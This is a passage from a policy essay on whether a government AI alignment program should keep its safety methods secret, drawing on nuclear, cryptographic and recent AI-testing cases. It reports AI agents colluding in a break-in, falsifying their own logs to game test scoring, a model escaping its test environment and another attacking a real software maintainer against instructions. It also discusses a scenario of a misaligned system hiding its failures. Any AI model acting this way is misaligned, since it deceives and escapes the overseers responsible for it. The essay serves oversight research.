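This argument does not require the program to have solved alignment. The example assumes a failure rate of 0.2 for the home program partly because the program might not have solved it. If its methods were hardly better than the published ones, the argument for sharing them would still be correct but unimportant, because sharing them would change little.

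### Coded locks for nuclear weapons

The United States has faced a similar choice before. A permissive action link (PAL) is a lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code. American engineers developed the first ones around 1960, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American nuclear weapons in Europe, where allied forces might otherwise have been able to seize and use them. The United States also had an interest in the Soviet Union having such locks on its own weapons, since a rogue Soviet officer could have started a nuclear war as easily as an American one.

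Jeffrey Ding (2024), in *Keep Your Enemies Safer*, studied why the United States sometimes helped rivals with this kind of technology and sometimes refused. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), he explains the difference by how complex the technology is and how much the two sides trust each other. A country can share a simple idea by describing it, but sharing a complex technology requires engineers from both sides to work together closely, and each side then risks exposing sensitive information.

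The Kennedy administration wanted the Soviet Union to know about the coded locks on American nuclear weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, explained their purpose in a public speech at an arms control conference in Michigan, without giving a design. This was useful because the basic idea was simple enough at the time that Soviet engineers could work out how to lock their own weapons. The Soviet Union did later develop coded locks, but it's hard to know how much it owed to American hints.

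By the 1990s, warhead locks were much more complex. Engineers had learned to bury them deep inside a warhead so that nobody could bypass them without ruining it. Advising another country on how to do this meant discussing how its warheads worked. Joint monitoring experiments in 1988 had built some trust between the American and Soviet sides. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the directors of the American and Russian weapons laboratories visited each other in early 1992. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information on warhead safety and security.

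In the 1990s, the Clinton administration decided against sharing the locks with China. The *New York Times* article *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (David Sanger and William Broad, 2007) reports that experts in the administration feared the technology would improve Chinese warheads and reveal how American ones worked. American and Chinese laboratories did cooperate for a few years on less sensitive matters, such as keeping track of nuclear material. That cooperation ended around 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American weapon designs.

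Sanger and Broad also describe how American officials debated sharing the locks with Pakistan, which was not a rival but whose weapons worried them. They did so at least twice, after Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Atomic scientists favored sharing them, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere concluded that it would break American law and international treaties. The United States instead spent almost $100 million on other help, including helicopters, night-vision equipment and training. Some Pakistani officials also suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

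These are only a few cases, and the countries differed in many ways besides trust and the complexity of the technology. The explanations for China's case are also hard to separate, because the administration both distrusted China and thought the technology would improve Chinese weapons.

The Soviet case is still encouraging for advocates of publishing alignment research. Some alignment techniques are brief enough to describe in a speech, and a rival could test a published idea on its own models without American engineers present. Pakistan's fear of a hidden switch also applies less to a method described in a paper than to finished software.

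If the best alignment methods depend on many small decisions about training, a rival may not be able to use them properly from a short description. Helping the rival further would mean discussing both sides' models in detail, which neither government is likely to allow. The program's findings might then reach allies but not the rival whose accident its government most feared.

A dual-use alignment method makes the model itself more powerful, whereas a lock doesn't increase a bomb's explosive force. A government that trusts its locks may still be willing to spread its weapons more widely. American officials withheld the locks from China partly because the locks might improve Chinese warheads, and they would have had a much stronger reason to withhold a dual-use alignment method.

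### Published methods and the Chinese model Kimi K3

Even if rivals can get a safety method, they may not use it. A recent example is Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on July 16, 2026. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of its hacking abilities, which found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write attack code or carry out offensive operations in tests.

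Kimi K3 was good at hacking, though well behind the best American models. The evaluators gave it a simulated company network with a 32-step attack path, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average it reached step 17, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest model with openly available weights. It completed the whole attack in one attempt out of ten. In a separate test on 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never took full control of its target, which the best models did in about half of the cases.

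The simulated network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a way in, so Kimi K3 might do worse against a real company. But Moonshot later released the model's weights, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore run it without asking Moonshot.

Developers have known for years how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and much of that work is public, so Moonshot could have read it. The result is therefore evidence against the third premise, at least in its simplest form, because it suggests that publishing a method doesn't guarantee that a rival will use it, or use it well.

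The evidence is limited, though. CAISI does not explain why the safeguards were weak, and Moonshot may have ignored the published methods or tried them and failed. The figures also do not compare Chinese safeguards with American ones, because the evaluators switched off the American closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability.

More importantly, this was a test of safeguards against misuse, and a model that helps a hacker may be doing exactly what its user wants. An alignment failure can go against what the developer itself wants. If a stranger uses Kimi K3 to attack someone's network, most of the harm falls on others, not Moonshot. Moonshot would have a much stronger reason to adopt a method that stopped the model from deceiving Moonshot itself. A company that publishes its weights also has less reason than most to spend money training a model to refuse requests, since users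 can retrain it to remove the refusals.

Khanna's letter describes an incident closer to an alignment failure, in which Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and reached the open internet. The researcher who reported it called the model "very good at following a goal by any means necessary" and thought it lacked safeguards against cheating or escape. This is a single incident, and better access to American methods might not have prevented it, since American models have also gone beyond the limits of their tests.

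The third premise may therefore be true of some methods and false of others. Rivals are most likely to adopt a safety method that also improves their products, and least likely to adopt one that slows them down or mainly protects other people. Chinese developers, for example, use human feedback to train their chatbots for the same commercial reasons as American developers. This complicates both sides of the argument, because the methods rivals would most want to use are also the ones with the strongest case for secrecy, while the ones that could safely be shared may go unused.

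Publication can still help with the second group if outside pressure encourages adoption. For instance, Chinese regulators could require a safeguard, or foreign customers could insist on it, but only if they know it exists.

### What the US-China talks would have to disclose

Governments can also share safety information with each other without publishing it. The United States and China agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). In September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

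*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes short statements from the two governments that are nearly identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". Both commit the countries to set up the channel and to "exchange views", with the next exchange due in or by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it wasn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

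In November the two presidents met again, in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

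None of these commitments requires either country to share a safety method. The talks would have to go further to reduce the danger of rival developers being left without safety methods, and how much each side had to reveal would depend on its goals.

A report of an accident would be the least revealing disclosure. If an AI system escaped from an American laboratory and began copying itself, Chinese officials would need to know what it was doing, which computers it had reached, and how to recognize it and shut it down, but not how it was trained. They would need the report within hours, and if the system belonged to a secret program, almost everything in the report would be classified. Executive Order 13526 allows an agency head to disclose classified information to people who aren't normally eligible for it in an emergency, if there is an imminent threat to life. An official might well hesitate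 to use that power for the first time to brief China in the middle of a crisis. The two governments could make such disclosures easier by agreeing beforehand on what counts as an incident and which facts they would always report.

A warning that a safety method had failed would have to include a way to check it, because Chinese developers might suspect that an American warning was a trick to slow them down. The United States could describe the test and the conditions under which the method failed, and ideally demonstrate the same failure on a model with open weights. Chinese researchers could then repeat the experiment without learning anything about the secret American model. If the failure appeared only in models much larger than the open ones, the United States would have to share some evidence from its own model or ask China to trust the warning without any.

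Sharing a working alignment method would reveal the most. The recipient might need details of the training data, the order of the training steps and the signs that something was going wrong. American scientists revealed less when they helped France with its nuclear warheads in the 1970s. They listened to French scientists describe their plans and said whether the plans were on the right track. Something similar might work for alignment, but France was an ally, and Chinese researchers would have to describe their own secret work first.

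To check the agreement on military decisions, each side would need to know how the other's armed forces use AI to choose targets and give orders, which is some of the most sensitive information either has. Having a human approve every strike gives only partial protection against a misaligned system, because the system may also supply the information the human uses to decide.

Talks can also reveal things neither side means to share. Chow reports that former American officials favor the AI safety dialogue partly because it would give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States. In the race model, such knowledge makes a race more dangerous, particularly if the two sides discover that they are nearly level. Negotiators could reduce that risk by discussing accidents, tests and methods but not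 comparing their best models.

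## Outside scrutiny and the quality of secret research

A program that kept its safety methods secret from rivals would still have to find out whether they worked. In open research, readers who had no part in the work often catch its mistakes. Classification removes most of those readers, leaving the program's staff and any outsiders the government clears.

### How open research catches mistakes

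In December 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues published a method for detecting what a language model believes, an early attempt at the kind of lie detector that Aschenbrenner's essay discusses. The method shows the model each question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no". Without using any information about which answers are right, it then looks for a pattern in the model's activations that gives the two versions probabilities adding up to one. Since exactly one of two opposite answers is true, the researchers hoped the pattern would track what the model took to be true, and in their tests it did fairly well.

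Burns and colleagues also released their code, so other people could repeat the work with small changes. In 2023 the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann did this with two such lie detectors and found that the detectors failed in basic ways, for example when sentences contained the word "not".

The same year, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a rival explanation for the original result. Many things besides truth come in pairs whose probabilities add up to one. To test this, they added a random word, either "banana" or "shed", to the end of each example, and the method often learned to detect which word had been added. They also proved that patterns unrelated to knowledge can satisfy the method's training goal perfectly.

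Critics can sometimes challenge a finding just by reanalyzing existing data. In 2022 researchers reported that some abilities appear suddenly as language models grow. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) rescored existing results and found that many of the jumps came from the scoring method. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, and the test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the model's expected score is p⁵. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the score jumps from 3 percent to 59 percent. Officials who relied on such a test to predict a dangerous ability would get very little warning.

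A classified program could do some of this itself.

| Check | What it needs | Inside a classified program |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | The code, the model and a second team | Possible if another cleared team has the time and computing power |
| Rival explanations | People who doubt the first team's assumptions | Possible, but only from people with access to the compartment |
| Reanalysis | The original data and permission to reuse it | Possible for cleared staff; outsiders have to wait for declassification |

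Secrecy would do the most harm to the search for rival explanations of research results. Two philosophers checked a machine-learning paper without anyone assigning them to it. A program that appointed its own critics would have to guess in advance who would have the useful objection.

Many mistakes also get through in open research. In 2021 NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, had two committees judge the same 882 papers, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Most of the useful checking happens after publication, and many papers never get any. Classifying an obscure paper that nobody was going to check would therefore prevent little scrutiny. The loss of scrutiny is greatest for results that many people would have relied on.

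### Kokotajlo's argument

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who left OpenAI in 2024, applies this worry to the most capable AI systems. He expects the builders of AGI to hide it for months because they will fear a public backlash, competitors who race harder, and a government that might shut them down. He guessed that, at the time of writing, laboratories typically announced a new ability three to nine months after it first appeared. AGI could lengthen that gap by doing much of the research itself, since a project with fewer people is easier to keep secret.

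Kokotajlo also expects the company to bring in the White House. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, whereas one who already knew about it would be more likely to see the whistleblower as a traitor. He is thus describing a company project under government protection. A state-run program would have the same small circle of people and much stronger legal powers to keep that circle small.

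Within that circle, a few dozen people would be responsible both for making the systems trustworthy and for judging whether they were. An equally small group of executives and officials would read the reports and decide which warnings to act on. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, researchers suggest retraining a model so that people can monitor its high-level thoughts. Retraining would take a lot of time and money, it would produce a weaker model, it might not work, and the present model is probably fine. Leaders in a race would find it easy to say no, especially if they had already approved the present model's training.

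He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned superhuman system whose owners believe it is aligned. Developers can notice and fix many failures, but a misaligned system may try to stop them from noticing. He argues that even one such failure could be catastrophic once the system was more capable than people and had wide access to computers.

Success would create a different danger, because the same few people would control the most powerful AI in the world and could use it to take over the government. Kokotajlo also imagines that leaders who made reckless decisions along the way might ask their AI how to avoid ending up on trial.

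He once opposed openness because he thought it would intensify the race. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals were already racing about as hard as they could, and that China would learn of the project anyway. He points out that officials hid the Manhattan Project from Congress more successfully than from the Soviet Union. This argument is stronger for China than for American competitors, who are probably worse at spying than the Soviets were and might speed up if they heard of a breakthrough. A national program that had absorbed those competitors wouldn't have this problem.

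Kokotajlo's numbers deserve little weight. He expects openness to bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to safety cases and the study of misalignment, but he doesn't say how he got the range. His odds for the various kinds of misalignment use labels that don't match his own list, and they add up to 95 percent. He says he isn't confident in the argument, and he is less confident in his remedy, which would let outside scientists study the latest models while the weights stayed secure. But his central point, that few people would read the reports, doesn't depend on the numbers.

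### What three visitors found at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behavior. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at the company, and METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on August 26.

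The visitors found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), people had previously believed one or two agents were responsible. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat, not primarily to steal the answers. Some had experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts, a problem for anyone who plans to check an AI system by reading its logs.

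METR had unusually good access. It read about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits to analyze the material. It took no payment. But OpenAI chose the dates under investigation, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. They agreed to exclude how the behavior had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. METR also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had shut off from its own researchers as well.

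OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. It let METR publish only 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, although METR's private version had more than 100. METR said the cuts included nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report. It also admitted that, while drafting, it worried a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, but it stood by its findings.

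METR got better evidence by pressing for it. OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and eventually provided a much fuller set. The three reviewers still couldn't read everything, so they relied on AI agents for most of the reading. They caught the agents making mistakes and expected that they had missed others.

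OpenAI published its own account the same day, and METR hadn't seen it beforehand. Forlini (2026) covered both accounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* and pointed out that OpenAI still hadn't disclosed everything.

Preparing for outside reviewers can itself expose mistakes. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had reached real computer systems during hacking tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found a set that the search had missed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

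### UK AISI's study of its own accident

UK AISI's position was more complicated because it was partly responsible for the testing accident in July. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on July 28, according to its *Incident Report* (2026), and the institute made the incident public a week later. Its researchers then studied why Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software maintainer. They were outsiders to the company that had trained the model, but their own institute had been involved in the test that went wrong.

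Järviniemi and colleagues tried to test whether the model had attacked because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was real. If so, better evidence should have stopped it. During a long task, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary, which the model then relies on. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation.

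With about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually say, if asked separately, that an attack would harm someone, but it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. A simple lack of information therefore can't explain the behavior. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, six of the eight models at least sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

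A few researchers at UK AISI and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts. UK AISI had the models' full reasoning but no information about how Anthropic had trained them. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the models for reaching whatever conclusion let them finish the task, but they call their evidence indirect.

The missing information also left a disagreement unresolved. Anthropic's newer models attacked less often, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the company and the institute disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models are more aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell, and they have given METR the transcripts for a separate review.

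These inquiries support only part of Kokotajlo's case. A few people with deep access learned things that thousands of outsiders with ordinary access probably couldn't have. A secret program could allow similar inquiries by clearing a few people, but it would decide whether anyone else read the results. If it withheld them, a researcher elsewhere who could have offered a third explanation for Mythos 5's behavior would not know about the behavior.

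### Skipjack and the key-escrow scheme

Cryptography has a longer history of the same arrangement. In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let police with a court order listen. It used Skipjack, a secret cipher designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American agency for codebreaking and secure communications. Many cryptographers distrusted a cipher they couldn't examine.

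The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets federal standards for encryption, invited 11 outside experts to review the cipher. They would need security clearances and would have to report publicly without revealing how the cipher worked. Six declined. Of the five who accepted, one worked at Sandia, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, and another at AT&T, which planned to sell telephones containing the chip. By late June, the five had met officials from NIST and the NSA for a few days, according to *technical review of the Slipjack algorithm* (Farber, 1993), a message sent to a mailing list at the time. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) gave their results on July 28. They saw no significant risk that anyone would find a shortcut for breaking the cipher, and judged that its strength didn't depend on secrecy.

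The five cleared reviewers reached the correct verdict on Skipjack. The government published the cipher on June 24, 1998, and other cryptographers immediately began trying to break it. *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts* (Biham, Biryukov and colleagues, 1998) describes an attack, found after a week, that easily breaks a version lacking just three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations, a basic step for combining bits. Within a year, members of that team had an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds, but nobody has published a practical attack on the whole cipher. Their work also helped to develop a new technique, impossible differential cryptanalysis, which cryptographers went on to use against other ciphers. A secret review couldn't spread new methods in this way.

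A weakness did turn up in the system around the cipher. Each Clipper chip attached a block of data to its messages. The police could use this block to recover the key with help from two agencies, each of which held half of another key. The receiving chip refused any message whose block failed a check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, experimented with a prototype card that used the same scheme and noticed that the check was only 16 bits long, which allows 65,536 possible values. By trying random blocks for about 42 minutes, a user could find one that passed the check but was useless to the police. The flaw let users evade police access without exposing their messages.

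Blaze needed only a device and the freedom to try odd things with it, and he didn't need to know how Skipjack worked. The five reviewers' July report covered the cipher and left the wider system for later, so they hadn't exactly missed the flaw. But people who heard that experts had approved Skipjack could easily have thought the approval covered Clipper too. An AI program's cleared reviewers might likewise certify a model's training while nobody tests the monitoring software around it.

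Skipjack's strength also reflects the quality of the NSA's people. By 1974 IBM's cryptographers had discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, but they kept it secret after talking to the NSA, which already knew the technique. Academic researchers published it only around 1990. Secret research can evidently be excellent, and even far ahead of open research, when an agency has spent decades building a large staff of specialists, but no government has such a staff for alignment.

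### The Dual_EC_DRBG standard

A published design can still contain a secret. In June 2006, NIST issued a standard for generating the random numbers that computers use to make encryption keys. One of its four methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a curve whose points can be added together. The notation sP means P added to itself s times. The generator keeps a secret number, s. At each step it outputs most of the x-coordinate of sQ, and the x-coordinate of sP becomes the next secret number. If whoever chose the points set P = dQ and kept d, they can work out the next secret number from an output, because d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP. They can then predict everything that follows. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but that leaves at most 65,536 possibilities to try.

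Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in August 2007, 14 months after the standard appeared. They couldn't show that anyone had d, because working it out from P and Q is too hard. The NSA, for its part, hadn't shown that it had chosen the points innocently. The method stayed in the standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, which suggested that the agency had planted the weakness. That month NIST advised against using the method, which it removed from the standard in a revision completed in 2015.

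Open scrutiny quickly exposed the problem, but it made little difference for six years because outsiders could only warn people. They had no power over the standard and no access to the one fact that would have settled the argument. If a published safety case depended on a classified test, readers might likewise see exactly where the argument could fail but be unable to find out whether it had.

### Whether openness would have caught the Castle Bravo error

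On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was about 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT, but the bomb's designers had predicted about 6. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*, whose radio operator died that September.

The error was about the lithium in the bomb's fuel, which was roughly 40 percent lithium-6 and 60 percent lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Fast neutrons also split the lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron, which added both fuel and neutrons to the explosion. The designers had thought that lithium-7 would contribute almost nothing. Harold Agnew, a physicist who worked on the tests, later told the historian Richard Rhodes that they had missed the reaction completely.

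Outside physicists could have measured that reaction without knowing anything about bombs, and publishing the measurement would have revealed no design. But they had no particular reason to study it, because the choice of fuel was secret. Only someone who knew both the physics and the design could have seen the danger. Even a second secret laboratory didn't help much. The government had set up Livermore partly to compete with Los Alamos, but a Livermore bomb in the same series of tests produced about a tenth of its expected yield.

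Disclosing the whole design might well have exposed the mistake, but it would also have shown the Soviet Union how to build the bomb. Disclosing only the physics probably wouldn't have exposed the mistake. The best chance of catching it was something in between, such as a public request for better measurements of light elements, which might have hinted at the fuel without revealing much else.

Outsiders later corrected the official account. Japanese scientists found uranium-237 in the ash that had fallen on the boat. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project, worked out from this that much of the explosion's energy came from splitting uranium, so the bomb produced far more radioactive fallout than the public had been led to believe. He published his conclusion in 1955.

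Kokotajlo makes a similar point about prediction with the example of SpaceX's Starship rocket. Its engineers have well-tested laws of physics and detailed simulations, but early launches still failed. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what goals a neural network will learn. If the first real test of a powerful AI system is also its first chance to do damage, developers could find the error too late.

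### Compartments, clearances and citizenship

Secrecy can also make the research itself worse. The physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos during the war, described how his colleague Emilio Segrè visited the uranium plant at Oak Ridge. Segrè saw workers moving large tanks of uranium solution and realized that they would soon handle enriched uranium the same way, which could start a chain reaction. The plant's staff didn't know that water makes this more likely, because the Army had kept the relevant physics from them. Feynman went to Oak Ridge to explain, and the plant changed its procedures.

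Feynman also supervised a group of young soldiers who did calculations without knowing what they were for. They solved three problems in nine months. After J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, got permission to tell them about the bomb, they solved nine in three months. Feynman thought knowing the purpose explained much of the difference, though the group had also improved its methods, which may account for some of it. Los Alamos was fairly open internally. Oppenheimer held regular meetings where cleared scientists from different groups discussed each other's problems, although General Groves would have preferred stricter barriers.

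Anyone attending such a meeting first needs a clearance. In late 2024, the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases took about 250 days on average, and Secret clearances took about 140, according to the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which conducts most clearance investigations. A 2004 law set a target of 60 days. By contrast, METR's visitors arrived at OpenAI on the evening of the same day the two sides agreed on the inquiry. Reviewers of a secret program could move that fast only if the government had chosen and cleared them before anything went wrong, when no one yet knew what expertise the problem would require.

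Many of the best candidates wouldn't qualify, because clearances generally go only to citizens. MacroPolo, a think tank, traced the careers of top AI researchers, meaning researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS in 2022. Of those working at American institutions, 38 percent had earned their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. A first degree doesn't establish citizenship, and some of these researchers have since become Americans. In rare cases, the government can also give foreigners limited access to specific information classified up to Secret, but not Top Secret.

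### Internal critics, inspectors and Congress

Defenders of secret programs can reply that such programs have their own scrutiny. Rival laboratories check each other's designs, inspectors general investigate complaints, and members of Congress can read classified material. These reviewers may know far more than outside critics who have to guess.

Secret institutions do sometimes correct large errors. In the late 1950s American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles able to reach the United States. In 1961 a new secret estimate, based partly on satellite photographs that outsiders didn't have, put the number at four. But the correction took about three years, during which the United States rushed to build missiles of its own. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, later wrote that the new number alone invalidated nearly all the classified studies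 he had read or worked on. The analysts had all started from the same forecasts, so their access to secrets hadn't made them independent of each other.

Internal critics can also be right and still fail to get a problem fixed promptly. In 1974 engineers at Sandia concluded that some older nuclear weapons might detonate in a plane crash or a fire, and a Sandia vice president formally warned the Atomic Energy Commission. According to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), the military put off many of the repairs for years because of cost and competing priorities. In December 1990 a panel of three cleared physicists, working for the House Armed Services Committee, supported the engineers' concerns. The review was a success for congressional oversight and for clearing respected outsiders, but it came 16 years after the warning. An AI program that expected to build superintelligence within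 two or three years would need a much faster response.

Members of Congress who object to a secret program also can't bring in outsiders who might persuade their colleagues. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, knew and understood how the government was interpreting its surveillance powers. In May 2011 he warned that Americans would be stunned to find out, but he couldn't say why. The public learned two years later, from Snowden's leaks, that the NSA was collecting records of most Americans' phone calls.

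Kokotajlo's picture of the White House also seems most plausible here. A president needs experts to judge a safety case, but each additional expert is another person who could leak information. Officials who worry about leaks will tend to consult people they already know, and those people may have helped approve the methods being judged.

The civilian board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes would be stronger than any of these arrangements because it could stop the project, but it would still depend on the project's staff to find and hand over the evidence. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to outside review, yet OpenAI's first selection of transcripts left out most of the agents that METR eventually studied, and Anthropic had overlooked an entire set. Board members would need enough time and their own technical staff to notice what was missing, and the right to demand it.

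## Classified testing of frontier models in the United States since June 2026

In June 2026 the US government set out to classify some of its testing of frontier models. This is the closest real case to a classified alignment program, but it covers only tests of how well models can hack computer systems. The companies still own their models and can publish what they learn about aligning them. But officials soon withheld much more than test questions, including the rules under which companies submit their models.

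### What CAISI tested and published before June

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute. In late 2024 it published joint reports with its British counterpart on tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its later public evaluations were mostly of Chinese models. In September 2025 it reported that AI agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were processing. Both businesses choosing a model and DeepSeek's own engineers could use that finding.

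Most of CAISI's testing never became public. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 5, 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

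The new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, announced in May, allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators need such settings when a test contains secrets, such as details of a nuclear weapon or a military network. Companies often supply models with some or all of their safeguards removed, so that refusals don't hide what the models can do. Experts from other agencies can take part in the testing. So the government could already test a company's model in secret before the June order, and the public learned only what CAISI chose to publish.

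### What Executive Order 14409 says

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Section 3, as printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a new system for testing models:

- The agencies develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
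- The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting other officials.
- Under a voluntary framework, developers can ask whether a model they are building is covered. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and help to choose those partners.
- The agencies share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".
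- Nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for developing, publishing or releasing a model.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. The order requires the agencies to consult the Commerce Department but doesn't name CAISI.

The order doesn't define "as appropriate", and its last section says it creates no rights anyone can enforce in court. A researcher who was refused an assessment therefore couldn't use the order to get it. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a North Carolina Republican, reads the order as letting the NSA director decide when to share. The text seems to let the director decide only which models are covered, and to leave sharing to the three agencies together. This matters because the NSA breaks into foreign computer systems as well as protecting American ones. The Congressional Research Service expects the review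 period to let agencies study both offensive and defensive uses of a model. If the NSA found a new way to use a model for attack, it would have a reason to keep the result secret even if publishing it would make the model safer.

The ban on mandatory licensing limits only what section 3 authorizes. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access to both worldwide within 90 minutes, according to *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over the framework by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government. Protect Democracy says nobody had used this export power to control access to an AI model before. At first, only trusted partners chosen by the government could use Mythos 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30.

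A company that declines to join the voluntary framework has to consider what else the government might do. The White House denied that it was supervising AI models. In a social media post quoted by the law firm King & Spalding (2026), it said that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

### How secret hacking tests could hide alignment findings

Executive Order 14409 doesn't mention alignment. The Congressional Research Service sees the order as part of a shift from the Biden administration's interest in AI safety, which included building human values into AI, to protecting AI and other systems from attack. The order would not require a company that studied why its model deceives people to give the government the results.

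Some of the most informative recent evidence about alignment came from hacking tests, including Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project and the break-in at Hugging Face. Evaluators were measuring the models' capabilities, but the transcripts also showed what the models would do without being told to.

If a model falsified its records during a classified benchmark, the transcript would probably be classified along with the test. An evaluator who noticed might then have to keep the discovery secret, even though it revealed nothing about the test questions. The company might learn of the problem, since the order allows agencies to share assessments with developers. Researchers at other companies, whose models might have the same fault, would depend on someone deciding it was appropriate to tell them.

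A second directive, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, is more closely related to alignment. Trump signed it on June 5 to speed up the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. According to the Congressional Research Service, it requires the AI systems they adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". To check whether a military model is controllable, evaluators would have to do something very like alignment research, and the government would have good reason to hide any weaknesses they found. Some alignment research could therefore become classified without an order that specifically addresses it.

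### The order to CAISI to stop publishing

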